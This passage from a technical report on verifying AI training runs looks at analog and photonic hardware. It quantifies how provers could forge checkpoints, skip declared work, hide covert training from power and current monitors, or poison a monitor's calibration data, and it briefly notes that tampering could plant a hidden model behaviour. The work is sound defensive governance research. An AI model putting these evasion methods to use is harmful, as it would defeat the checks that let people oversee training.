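How much this helps depends on whether successive updates point the same way. Assume that every step moves the weights equally far, and let ρ be the average cosine of the angle between the updates from any two steps. It is 1 if they all point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If r₁ is the noise ratio for one step, the ratio for a stretch of k steps is

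r_k = r₁ / √(1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Over a stretch of k = 100 steps, the noise ratio falls from r₁ = 1 to 0.1 if ρ is 1 and to 0.30 if ρ is 0.1, but doesn't fall if ρ is 0. To bring the ratio below 0.24, the verifier needs stretches of at least 18 steps if ρ is 1, about 160 if it is 0.1 and about 1,600 if it is 0.01.

The last part of a training run may be the easiest to forge. By then, ρ is probably low because the updates depend more on random differences between batches and less on steady progress. The relative error of each gradient can also rise. In *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks*, Pai, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured gradients on a photonic chip set at various distances from a target matrix. The gradients became less accurate as the chip got closer to the target. The researchers attributed this mainly to uncorrected flaws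 in the circuit, such as lost light and heat spreading between components.

A longer stretch also gives small differences more time to grow. The formula assumes that noise from an early step stays the same size, but it changes the weights, and so changes every later gradient. In the ResNet-20 tests by Jia and colleagues, the error for the full run of 78,000 steps was nearly 1,000 times the error for a single step. Independent errors would have grown by √78,000, or about 280 times. (The comparison is rough, because the single-step figure is rounded and the full-run error is close to the distance between two unrelated models.)

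Jia and colleagues also varied the learning rate, with a checkpoint every 12 steps. The error changed little at lower rates but jumped when they raised the rate to 1. They suggest that training had become unstable, so tiny differences led to different weights within a few steps.

Even modest growth in the differences between runs limits how long a stretch should be. Suppose all the updates point the same way, but any existing difference between two runs grows by 1% per step. The noise ratio falls to about 17% of its single-step value at 80 steps, then rises to 46% by 300 steps. If differences shrink during training, as they can when the model settles into a minimum of the loss, longer stretches would work better than the formula predicts.

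The verifier can't know in advance which effect will be larger, so the safest course would be to repeat honest stretches of several lengths, at several points in training, and choose the interval with the lowest measured r.

### Uneven noise

The distance formulas don't require every weight to have the same amount of noise, because squared lengths still add up on average as long as the errors are independent. But a prover can exploit a single tolerance for the whole model, because it pools the noise from all the weights. Suppose 1% of the weights have all the noise, while the other 99% come out the same in every honest run. A prover could put an error of length r into that 99% and still pass, even though any difference there would prove tampering. Setting a separate tolerance for each layer would reduce this risk.

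Errors of the same length can also do different amounts of damage. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from scratch and switched successive parts of the calculation to 4-bit numbers. Most of the harm came from using 4-bit numbers for the gradients of the weights. Mixing the values together in a fixed way before rounding made training stable again, but random rounding and randomised mixing didn't. Cim and colleagues conclude that patterned errors in sensitive parts of the gradient calculation caused the instability, not a lack of randomness.

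This is a reason for caution about the 58% limit, because Chmiel and colleagues derived it by assuming that rounding errors are random and equally large in every weight. It also shows that any verifier who checks only the length of the residual will accept a harmful pattern as readily as harmless noise.

### Errors that repeat

Some hardware errors are the same on every run, and others change from one reading to the next. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) describes training with both kinds. Each network has its own fixed mismatch between devices, and every voltage reading contains fresh noise.

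The fixed errors matter when the verifier and prover use different chips. If f is the length of these errors as a fraction of the update's length, the noise ratio in the formulas becomes √(r² + f²). Spacing checkpoints further apart can reduce r but not f, so the ratio can't fall below f. In lithium memory, step size differs between devices by about 10%, which keeps f well below 0.24. In the resistive memory array with the improved material, it differs by 78%. With a safety factor of 3, a verifier using another such array would accept an unchanged checkpoint however far apart the checkpoints were, unless it could correct for each device.

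Fixed errors can also push honest training steadily in one direction. Wu, Xiao and colleagues analyse devices whose responses to up and down pulses differ by an amount that depends on their present conductance. Equal numbers of up and down pulses then don't cancel, and the weight drifts towards the point where the two responses match. Suppose an up pulse raises a weight by 0.8 steps and a down pulse lowers it by 1.2. If those responses stay constant, 50 of each lower the weight by 20 steps. Random variation of 30% per pulse would change that total by only about 3 steps.

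Re-execution on the same chip would reproduce this drift. An idealised digital reference would not, so the honest prover would show a large error in a consistent direction, as would someone deliberately steering the model. The 1/3 threshold therefore applies only if the reference includes the chip's actual response to pulses.

### Adaptive optimisers

The calculations so far treat the update as a gradient multiplied by one learning rate. Developers usually train transformers with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which Wu, Gokmen and colleagues used. These optimisers divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's recent size, so weights with small gradients still change substantially.

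An adaptive optimiser can amplify noise in the gradient. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, each with noise of 0.1, the noise ratio for the pair is about 0.14 under an ordinary optimiser. If an adaptive optimiser divides each noisy gradient by its typical size, the first weight's move is nearly all signal and the second's is nearly all noise. The ratio for the pair rises to 1, which puts a chip that looked safe at the higher threshold. Noise in the pulses isn't amplified this way because it enters after the optimiser has scaled the gradients.

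AdamW also averages gradients over time, which helps the verifier. At a common setting, the new gradient makes up 10% of the average and the logged history makes up the rest. The verifier re-executes a step from that logged history, so only a tenth of the noise in the new gradient enters the average. If the gradient has been steady, this cuts the noise ratio for a single step by a factor of ten.

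But a forger can also exploit the averaging. If the prover logs a made-up history that points towards the stolen weights, the verifier's own re-execution will move in that direction, because 90% of the average comes from the forged record. To prevent this, the verifier has to re-execute and compare the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, and those averages need their own noise tolerance.

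## Could a prover do less work than declared and blame the hardware?

Yes, if the hardware is noisy enough, and the prover's best method is usually to leave examples out of each batch. On a photonic chip with a noise ratio of 5%, a prover that declares very large batches could skip about 80% of the examples and still pass a tolerance set at three times the gap that honest training typically produces. Skipping layers saves little work relative to the error it causes, and using lower precision falls between the two. The prover could use the skipped work to overcharge a customer or to free machines for training that a treaty forbids. Checks based on power readings and chip counts don't depend on the tolerance, but they have other weaknesses.

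Updates computed with less work than declared must meet the same limits as fabricated ones. The limit is e ≤ r if the result is noise-free and there is no safety margin, or e ≤ 4r if the prover trains on the noisy hardware and the safety factor is 3. The calculations below are original, use the 4r limit, and assume plain gradient descent unless another optimiser is named.

### Leaving out part of each batch

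The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient that the whole dataset would give, because each example pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measure how much the examples disagree with a quantity called the gradient noise scale. In its simpler form it is

B_noise = (variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all weights) / (squared length of the whole-dataset gradient)

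A batch of B examples gives a gradient whose typical error is √(B_noise / B) times the length of the whole-dataset gradient. When B equals B_noise, the typical error is as long as the whole-dataset gradient.

Suppose that the prover declares B examples but uses only m of them. The verifier re-executes the step with all B. The m examples are part of the larger batch, so the two averages share some of their sampling error, and the difference between them is

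√(B_noise · (1/m − 1/B))

times the length of the whole-dataset gradient. Using half the batch makes this √(B_noise / B), which is 100% when B equals B_noise and 10% when B is 100 times larger.

The verifier compares the error with the update from the full declared batch. Sampling error makes that update somewhat longer than one based on the whole-dataset gradient. Dividing by √(1 + B_noise / B) corrects for this and gives e = 71% in the first case and just under 10% in the second. The next table shows how much of each batch a prover could leave out with a safety factor of 3.

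| Noise ratio r | B equal to B_noise | B 10 times B_noise | B 100 times B_noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (photonic, gradient at 10% of range) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5% (photonic, gradient at 1% of range) | 7% | 31% | 80% |
| 16% (optical error signal after 20 hours) | 45% | 82% | 98% |

At noise ratios above about 24%, the prover doesn't need any examples, because an unchanged checkpoint passes.

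Which column applies depends on the task and the stage of training. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs. The noise scale reached between 500,000 and a million tokens for language models, tens of thousands of images for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and hundreds of images for image generators. The original proof-of-learning experiments used batches of 128 images, which is tiny by that standard. If the noise scale were 10,000 images, halving such a batch would leave an error of 99%.

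The noise scale rises as the loss falls, and at a given loss it depends little on model size. A batch size that suits the end of a run can therefore be far above the noise scale at the beginning, which is when a prover could leave out the largest part of each batch.

Large batches may also be more common than one would expect from the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues proposed the noise scale as a guide to the largest batch worth using, since larger ones add computation but little progress. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights by restarting training from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes. The largest batch that did no harm levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, several orders of magnitude above the noise scale. Aach and colleagues found a much smaller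 gap for language models and point out that Merrill and colleagues used a more generous definition of a useful batch. If Merrill and colleagues are right, an efficient honest developer could be working in the table's last column.

The prover also chooses the batch size to declare, and a large declared batch takes little compute if the prover processes only a fraction of it. A verifier could ask the prover to justify a declared batch size far above the measured noise scale.

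The shortcut damages the model least where it is easiest to hide. According to McCandlish and colleagues, the progress from one step at the best learning rate is proportional to 1 / (1 + B_noise / B), where B is the batch size. When B equals B_noise, halving the batch cuts this from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of one third. When B is 100 times B_noise, the loss is about 1%.

Spacing checkpoints further apart wouldn't expose the missing examples if the prover omits them at random, because the errors average out over several steps as hardware noise does. On a photonic multiplier, the noise is in the gradient, so AdamW's averaging shrinks it as much as the prover's error and the prover gains nothing. In pulsed memory, the noise enters after the averaging, so only the prover's error shrinks.

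### Reusing gradients and skipping steps or layers

A prover could save almost all of a step's computation by using the previous step's gradient again. McCandlish and colleagues note that two very large batches, drawn at random, have almost the same gradient. For smaller batches the difference is considerable. The sampling errors in the old and new gradients are independent, so

e = √(2 · B_noise / (B + B_noise))

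plus a contribution from the movement of the weights between the two steps. This is 14% when B is 100 times B_noise. When B equals B_noise it is 100%, so the reused gradient is no closer to the honest update than no update at all.

If the checkpoints are several steps apart, the prover can run half the steps with twice the learning rate. As long as the gradient changes slowly, this is equivalent to using half the examples between checkpoints. With B equal to B_noise and 100 steps between checkpoints, the error is about 10% of the combined update. Skipping steps without raising the learning rate leaves a larger error. Leaving out a tenth of the updates makes the total 10% too short if they all point the same way, and gives an error of √0.1, or 32%, if they are perpendicular.

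Freezing layers saves little computation for the error it causes. An ordinary training step has three parts that take roughly equal computation: calculating the network's output, passing the error back through the layers, and working out the gradient for each layer's weights. A prover who freezes the first tenth of the layers avoids the last two parts for those layers, which saves about 7% of the computation. If every layer's update is equally long, the error is again √0.1, or 32%. Halving a large batch saves seven times as much computation and causes a smaller error. Freezing layers is also easy to detect with a separate tolerance for each layer, because the frozen layers are missing their whole update.

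### Using lower precision

The 4-bit format on recent NVIDIA chips can represent 4 and 6 but not 5, so a 5 is rounded to one or the other, an error of 20%. The typical error is about 10% for one number and 14% for the product of two. A long sum of such products has about the same relative error if the terms have random signs. The next table compares estimates like these with the noise ratios of analog and photonic hardware.

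| Source of error | Typical size, relative to the correct result |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (bfloat16) | 0.2% |
| Photonic multiplication, gradient at 10% of range | 0.5% |
| 8-bit arithmetic (the more precise of two common formats) | 3.5% |
| Photonic multiplication, gradient at 1% of range | 5% |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 14% |
| Optical error signal, repeated after 20 hours | 16% |
| Lithium electrochemical memory, one pulse | 30% |

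The digital figures cover a single multiplication step. A complete gradient passes through many layers, so its error is probably larger. Chmiel and colleagues advise switching to higher precision once the noise reaches 58% of the gradient, which implies that 4-bit error can reach that level before a run ends.

With r = 5% and a safety factor of 3, the prover can hide an error of 20%. The error from one 8-bit multiplication is well below that limit, and the error from a 4-bit one is slightly below it. A GPU check as tight as TAO's, which allows discrepancies of around 0.001%, would catch either immediately.

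In a hybrid system, the prover could cut the precision of the GPU's share of the work and attribute the error to the photonic share. The saving can be large. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speeds of the A100, an NVIDIA GPU, as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

Analog hardware allows an even simpler shortcut. Averaging repeated readings reduces noise, so a prover might declare that it takes 34 readings of every result. If the tolerance includes a safety factor of 3, the prover could take only two. Its noise would be √17 ≈ 4.1 times the declared level, and the gap between its results and the verifier's would just fit within the tolerance. The prover would skip 94% of the readings, and the extra error would be genuine hardware noise. A verifier could detect this only by knowing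 how much noise to expect.

### How well do checks on model outputs detect lower precision?

Undeclared precision cuts are already a concern for customers who pay a company to run a language model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests for detecting them. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a provider and a verifier using the same random seed should nearly always choose the same one. In the first test, the verifier scores how far each of the provider's tokens is from the verifier's own choice, then averages the scores. The second test compares compressed activations, which the provider has to record.

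The first test distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from an honest 16-bit one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and the second did so within two tokens. The first test typically needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits. Cankaya likewise found that number format and precision usually affected a GPU's results more than the chip model, the batch size or the way the work was divided among chips.

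These tests work because honest GPUs agree closely, and they weaken when the verifier has to accept more variation. Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different GPUs and configurations to set the range of honest behaviour. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic test could then no longer reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens, although it still detected reduced precision. One honest software package differed from the rest by about as much as the 8-bit change did. They left it out of their main comparison because accepting that much variation would have made the cheat look normal. A verifier of analog hardware can't exclude the variation this way, because the declared chip itself produces it.

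### What is the saving worth?

A contractor can make money by doing less work than declared. If a customer pays $1 million for a run and the contractor processes only half of each batch, about $500,000 of that is for work that nobody did.

Under a limit on training, a prover who does less work than declared gains spare computing capacity. Large training runs usually split each batch among many chips, so a prover who skips half of each batch can process the rest on half the chips, report that all of them are busy, and use the other half for something else.

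Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, provides figures for a small example. One proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Rahman estimates that 32 H100 GPUs, costing about $1.6 million with their supporting equipment, could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations within two years. Suppose that a prover has 64 of these chips and declares three permitted runs of just under 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations each, enough to keep every chip busy for the two years. If it skips half the work, 32 chips are enough for the declared runs. The other 32 can train a model above the limit. (The example uses GPUs because no analog hardware trains at this scale.)

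A prover could combine spare chips at several sites. Rahman's estimate is for two groups of 16 chips connected by an ordinary 100-megabit internet line. This is possible because recent methods let each group train for several steps before exchanging results.

A prover could also run undeclared work on the same chip as declared work. Cankaya warns that a prover might add unreported inputs to a batch and rely on rounding differences to hide them. On GPUs, extra inputs usually change the last digits of the other results, so a verifier who can reproduce the arithmetic exactly has a good chance of noticing. On analog hardware, noise would hide a change that small.

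### Does the model suffer?

Standard measures of a model's quality can miss the damage from doing less work than declared, so a customer may not catch the prover by testing the model. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) compared 16-bit training with simulated 4-bit training, using small language models and invented biographies that each appeared between 1 and 256 times. When the models trained only on biographies, the 4-bit model's loss was about 0.5% worse, but it needed 1.32 times as many exposures to a fact to learn it equally well. When the biographies were mixed into web text, the figures were 2% and 1.52 times.

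Lu and Zhang then took 16-bit training and added random noise to the gradients, about as large as the error from 4-bit gradient calculations. This slowed the learning of facts by about as much as the 4-bit calculations did. Noisy hardware could therefore cause the same weakness in an honestly trained model. A customer who found that a model was poor at rare facts would not know from this whether the contractor had done less work than declared.

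Lower precision can also ruin a training run. Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, trained nearly a thousand language models, most of them in 8-bit or 6-bit formats, with up to about 1.7 billion weights. Some low-precision runs became unstable and never recovered, especially with larger models that trained for longer. All the 16-bit runs converged. The researchers traced the failures mainly to rounding errors that biased the gradient in a consistent direction.

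This risk would deter a careless prover more than a careful one. Training recovered when the team used low precision only to calculate the network's output, or kept the activations in 16 bits. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, some models matched full 16-bit training. A prover who wants the declared run only as cover for another run also has little reason to care how good the declared run's model is.

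### Evidence from power, current and chip counts

A verifier can also measure the machines' energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much undeclared computation an A100 could do without making its total energy use look suspicious. Energy alone is weak evidence because the energy per operation varies so much. In their tests, changing the number format altered it by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data by a factor of nearly two. A prover can choose data that reduce the energy needed for the declared work, and use the energy saved for undeclared computation.

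They express hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. If the verifier has an energy reading and has confirmed the number format, a cautious upper bound on the hidden work is 1.16 machines' worth. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. They also built a schedule that hid 0.41. Re-executing the declared work to measure its energy lowers the bound to 0.34, and adding assumptions about the hidden work and the machine's idle power lowers it to 0.059. Both lower bounds also require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no method deployable today can provide.

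All these figures assume that the declared work was done. The bound is normally zero for a fully occupied machine, because no time is left for anything else. But if the prover skips half of the declared training, half of the machine's time is free. Undeclared training of the same kind would use about as much energy as the work it replaced, so the total would look normal. Energy readings are more useful against a contractor who leaves the spare machines idle, since the total would then be too low.

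The pattern of the current over time contains more information than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to a power cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The GPU ran a language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work was idling and inference (using a finished model), and the prohibited work was training. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so the detector flagged anything unfamiliar and needed no examples of cheating.

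Kimpson tried five ways of hiding the training: alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of the steps, padding the workload and limiting the chip's power. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training alternated with inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

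The weak point was the recording of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 in that recording, the detector missed every window of the best-hidden run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and test the monitor with known training similar to what a prover might hide.

The study covered one GPU and one small model, and none of the evasions adapted to the detector. It didn't include analog or photonic chips, whose current may look quite different. It tested for training hidden behind inference, but a prover who uses updates that take less work would hide one training run behind another, and the two might draw very similar currents. The detector flagged training even when the program discarded every update, so an alarm doesn't show that a model was learning, or from which data.

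A verifier that counts chips doesn't need to know what each one is doing. If all the chips at a site could perform only 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the period of an agreement, the prover couldn't exceed a limit of 10²⁴ there, however much work it skipped. The verifier would also have to count the chips at other sites, since a prover could combine them. Network monitoring could help with that, although low-communication training produces much less traffic than usual. Even at one byte per weight, a finished copy of the 91-billion-weight model in Rahman's example would be 91 gigabytes, which would take about two hours to send off the site on a 100-megabit line.

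## How does a wider tolerance trade missed spoofs against false accusations?

Widening the tolerance makes false accusations rarer and missed spoofs more likely. The size of this tradeoff depends mostly on how accurately the verifier knows the hardware's normal noise level. If the verifier knew it exactly, a tolerance 0.6% above the typical gap between honest runs would limit false accusations to one honest run in 100, even with 1,000 checks per run. If the verifier's estimate could easily be off by 30%, the tolerance might have to be more than twice the typical gap. A prover could then pass without doing any training if the noise were at least a third as large as the update.

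These figures assume, as before, that the noise is independent from run to run and spread evenly over the weights. They are original, as are the other calculations below without a cited source.

### The smallest and largest acceptable tolerance

Fang and colleagues describe the trade-off in two lemmas. Suppose many honest provers run the same training from the same checkpoint. Hardware noise gives each a slightly different update g, and the average of these updates is ḡ. The verifier accepts any update within δ of ḡ.

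The first lemma concerns honest provers. If the verifier wants to accept at least a share τ of their updates, there is a smallest tolerance that will do it:

δ_min = the smallest δ for which P(‖g − ḡ‖ ≤ δ) ≥ τ

Here P means probability, and ‖g − ḡ‖ is the distance between the two updates. The second lemma concerns spoofs. If ĝ is a spoofed update and the verifier wants to accept at most a share λ of them, there is a largest tolerance:

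δ_max = the largest δ for which P(‖ĝ − ḡ‖ ≤ δ) ≤ λ

When δ_min is below δ_max, any tolerance between them meets both aims, and Fang and colleagues would use δ_min. When δ_min is above δ_max, no tolerance meets both. (In their paper, a "true positive" is an honest update that the verifier accepts, so a "false positive" is a missed spoof. Writers on alarms usually mean the reverse, and call a false accusation a false positive.)

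If a prover spoofs an update of length 1 by logging unchanged weights, the spoof lies at a distance of 1 from ḡ. On lithium memory, with a noise ratio of 0.3, honest updates lie about 0.3 from ḡ, so a tolerance of 0.5 accepts them and rejects the spoof. On metal-oxide memory, with a noise ratio of 2, honest updates lie about 2 from ḡ, so any tolerance that accepts them also accepts the spoof.

The lemmas prove that the bounds exist but don't give a way to calculate them, which would require the missing model of training noise. The second lemma also assumes that the verifier knows how spoofs are distributed. A prover who knows δ can choose spoofs that fall inside it, so a low rate of missed spoofs in one set of tests may not hold for other forgers.

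*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested a check outside training, on workflows that chain together calls to a language model, and the share of spoofs it missed varied widely with the kind of forgery. Honest answers in these workflows vary between runs, so the verifier repeats a call and measures how far the two answers differ in meaning. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to a different question. The same threshold accepted 27 of 29 answers that a forger made up for the right question, even though the verifier took the median of five repeats. More repeats wouldn't have helped, because they only measure the distance more precisely.

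Alimoğlu did better by setting a separate threshold for each execution. This caught 19 of the 29 fabrications without rejecting any honest results, while the best fixed threshold that rejected none caught 9. The separate thresholds also caught 11 of 15 attempts by an attacker designed to beat them. With three repeats instead of five, however, they rejected 3 of 15 honest results.

### How false rejections add up

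Because one failed stretch is enough to reject a log, the chance of a false accusation grows with the number of checks. If each check wrongly rejects an honest stretch with probability p, and the checks are independent, then n checks reject an honest run with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, 1,000 checks reject 63% of honest runs. Making fewer checks would reject fewer honest runs but let more cheats through. The next table assumes that the prover fabricated 1% of the stretches and that a fabricated stretch always fails its check.

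| Number of checks | Honest runs rejected if p = 0.1% | Dishonest runs caught | Value of p that keeps rejected honest runs to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% | 0.001% |

A verifier could also tolerate a few failures. An honest run with 1,000 checks and p = 0.1% fails one check on average, and fails five or more only about 0.4% of the time. A verifier who rejects a run only after five failures would still catch a thief who invented the entire log, but would probably miss a prover who tampered with only two or three stretches. That much tampering may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour near the end of training.

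### Why the verifier needs a margin

In a large network, cutting p from 0.1% to 0.001% requires only a slightly wider tolerance, because the length of the noise varies little between runs. The length combines the errors in all the weights, so unusually large errors in some offset unusually small ones in others. With N weights, the standard deviation of the length across runs is about 1/√(2N) of its average, which gives the 0.14% for ResNet-20.

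If these variations follow a normal distribution, a false-rejection rate of 0.1% requires a tolerance 3.1 standard deviations above the typical honest gap, or 0.4%. A rate of 0.001% requires 4.3 standard deviations, or 0.6%. Making the check a hundred times less likely to reject an honest stretch therefore widens the tolerance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Such a narrow margin works only if the verifier's estimate of the noise is accurate. Suppose the tolerance is 0.6% above the typical gap and both parties' chips warm up, making them 2% noisier. The typical honest gap is then well outside the tolerance, and nearly every honest check fails. Differences between chips can have the same effect, as when honest logs from a V100 fail a tolerance measured on another type of GPU.

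The next table shows how much margin this uncertainty requires, assuming the error in the verifier's estimate of the typical gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% or 30%. Each tolerance is wide enough to keep false accusations to 1% of runs when each run has 1,000 checks.

| Uncertainty in the noise level | Tolerance, relative to the typical honest gap | Noise ratio at which an unchanged checkpoint passes |
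|---|---|---|
| None | 1.006 | 0.99 |
| 10%, same error throughout the run | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 10%, new error at each check | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| 30%, same error throughout the run | 1.70 | 0.46 |
| 30%, new error at each check | 2.28 | 0.33 |

With a safety factor of 3, the value in the last column would be 0.24, so careful calibration could matter for some hardware. Lithium memory, at 0.30, is unsafe with that factor but safe with any of the tolerances in the table. Phase-change memory, at 0.60, is safe only with the tolerances in the first two rows. No calibration helps with metal-oxide memory at one pulse per weight.

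An error that lasts the whole run needs less margin because the 1,000 checks then pass or fail together. If a chip is noisier than expected, an honest run fails nearly every check by a similar amount, and a verifier who sees this pattern should recalibrate before accusing anyone. But a prover who takes the same shortcut at every step can produce the same pattern.

On GPUs, the normal error seems to be much steadier. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) describes a check on matrix multiplications for people who don't trust whoever reports the results. Alpay and Başaran set the tolerance at three times the largest error in correct repeats of a multiplication. They stressed the GPU with prolonged heat and with a program that made its power draw swing sharply, and neither changed the tolerance.

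Even there, a tolerance four times as wide would have missed real faults. With a tolerance of about 0.0006 for 16-bit multiplication, the check flagged two faults that Alpay and Başaran introduced. Flipping one bit in a correct result produced an error of 0.0020, and using 8-bit multiplication produced an error of 0.0016.

### Who should measure the noise?

The prover shouldn't set the noise level, because overstating it would give the prover more room to cheat. If the true noise ratio is 0.2 and the prover persuades the verifier that it is 0.4, the tolerance rises from 0.28 to 0.57 of the update's length, even with no safety margin. A prover that calculates its updates digitally, without noise, could then hide an error of 0.53 instead of 0.2.

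The prover could easily overstate the noise by offering its worst chip for testing, running it hot, averaging fewer readings than usual, or adding random numbers in software. It could also measure the noise honestly on a warm day and cheat on a cool one.

The verifier, or a laboratory that both sides trust, should therefore do the measuring. It would pick chips at random from those the prover has declared and test them without warning, under their normal working conditions. The most useful test would take short stretches that the verifier chose from early and late in training and repeat each one many times. The prover would also have to commit in advance to settings that affect the noise, such as the operating temperature and the number of readings it averages.

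Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, relying partly on measurements by the companies that run the plants. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors may watch an operator calibrate its instruments, have the operator measure standards that the IAEA supplies, and take samples for their own analysis. They compare the operator's accuracy with published targets for each measurement method, which laboratories should be able to meet under normal conditions. Similar targets for each type of analog chip would make it harder for a prover to pass off an unusually noisy machine as normal.

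The IAEA also estimates measurement errors from years of paired readings, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same items. It then works out how much of the error comes from each. A verifier of training could do this by re-executing a stretch twice. If the two re-executions are 0.42 apart, the verifier's noise ratio is 0.42 / √2 ≈ 0.3. If the log is typically 0.58 from a re-execution, the prover's noise ratio is √(0.58² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.5. If both sides use the same model of chip, the prover would have to explain why its noise is larger than the verifier's.

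However, this method can't distinguish noise from cheating. Bonner, Burr and colleagues warn in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (2017) that the standard way of separating the two parties' errors doesn't account for the possibility that the operator falsified its readings. In a training log, a deliberate error would count as part of the prover's noise, and a verifier that calibrated on past logs would widen the tolerance to fit it. The verifier should therefore calibrate on runs that it controls.

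Noise figures for individual components aren't a safe substitute. Bonner and colleagues call it "dark uncertainty" when measurements vary more than the known sources of error can explain. The noise ratios for analog hardware given earlier come from component measurements, so complete systems may well be noisier than those ratios suggest.

A calibration can also mistakenly include differences caused by software settings. In one of Alimoğlu's early runs, two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart, above the threshold of 0.608, because the software had picked up settings from the computer it was running on. Honest answers agreed much better after Alimoğlu fixed the settings.

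States may find it hard to get the access to each other's chips that good calibration requires. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss a trade-off between transparency and security: governments believe that revealing enough to prove compliance can make them less secure. Repeated tests on a rival's chips could reveal how those chips work. A state might prefer to test its own chips and report the result, but it would then control the number it has most reason to exaggerate.

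### How many accusations would be false?

Even a low false-accusation rate can mean that most accusations are false, if few provers cheat. Suppose that a verifier checks 1,000 runs, 10 of which are dishonest, with a test that catches 90% of the dishonest runs and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones. The verifier makes 9 correct accusations and about 10 false ones, so an accused prover is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. With a false-accusation rate of 4.4%, the highest in SciCheck's tests, the verifier would make about 44 false accusations alongside the 9 correct ones, so about five in six would be false.

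To bring the share of accusations that are false down to a tenth, the false-accusation rate must be 0.1% per run. With 1,000 independent checks per run, that means 0.0001% per check. As before, the extra tolerance needed is tiny if the verifier knows the noise level and large if it doesn't.

If the checks deter most would-be cheats, a larger share of accusations will be false, because those that remain come mainly from honest provers with bad luck or badly calibrated chips. A high share of false accusations therefore doesn't mean that the checks are useless.

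Re-executing the failed stretches before accusing anyone would prevent some false accusations. The second run isn't fully independent of the first, because the logged update contains the same noise both times. Re-execution also won't help if the verifier is using the wrong noise level, since the stretch will probably fail again for the same reason. A second test is more informative if it runs on a different chip with a new calibration.

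### What does an accusation cost?

In a commercial contract, both errors cost money. Suppose a provider charges $1 million for a training run and forfeits the fee if its log fails the check. An honest provider who expects this to happen 1% of the time has to charge about $10,000 more to break even. If one provider in 100 skips half the work, cheating costs the average customer $5,000. Even a check that caught every cheat would save money only if more than 2% of providers would cheat without it, which is quite possible.

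The parties could reduce the harm from false accusations by agreeing that a failed check leads first to a larger re-execution, and to a lost fee only if that fails too. The verifier could then use a tighter tolerance for the first check, because a mistake there would require some extra computing time but wouldn't forfeit the whole fee.

Between states, the harm from either error is hard to estimate. A missed spoof could conceal a training run that the treaty forbids, and Cankaya warned that repeated false accusations could destroy the treaty. Each state is likely to be both prover and verifier, as Harack and colleagues point out, so a state that demands a tight tolerance for its rival has to accept the same risk of false accusations itself. They also argue that no verification tool is perfect and that states will often need to combine several. A failed check of a training proof might lead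 to an inspection or a review of power records before either government treats it as a violation.

### How nuclear accounting handles the same problem

The IAEA has set alarm rates under measurement error for decades. At plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, operators regularly compare what should be there with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

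Because of measurement errors, the result is rarely zero, even when nothing is missing. A state could therefore remove some material and leave the shortfall in the books, hoping that it passes for measurement error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF", where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. It is similar to passing off a fabricated update as hardware noise.

The alarm threshold is a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the measurement error in the balance. The IAEA glossary describes thresholds of 2σ or 3σ and gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability. Bonner and colleagues use a 5% false-alarm rate, which puts the threshold at 1.65σ. A loss must then be at least 3.3σ to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The agency's benchmark is 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. To detect a loss that size at these rates, the agency needs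 a σ of no more than about 2.4 kilograms.

Large plants can't meet that standard. In an example from the same paper, a plant handles 800 kilograms a year, 100 times the benchmark amount, with a measurement error of 0.5%, so σ is 4 kilograms. The next table shows how the two kinds of error trade off over a year at that plant.

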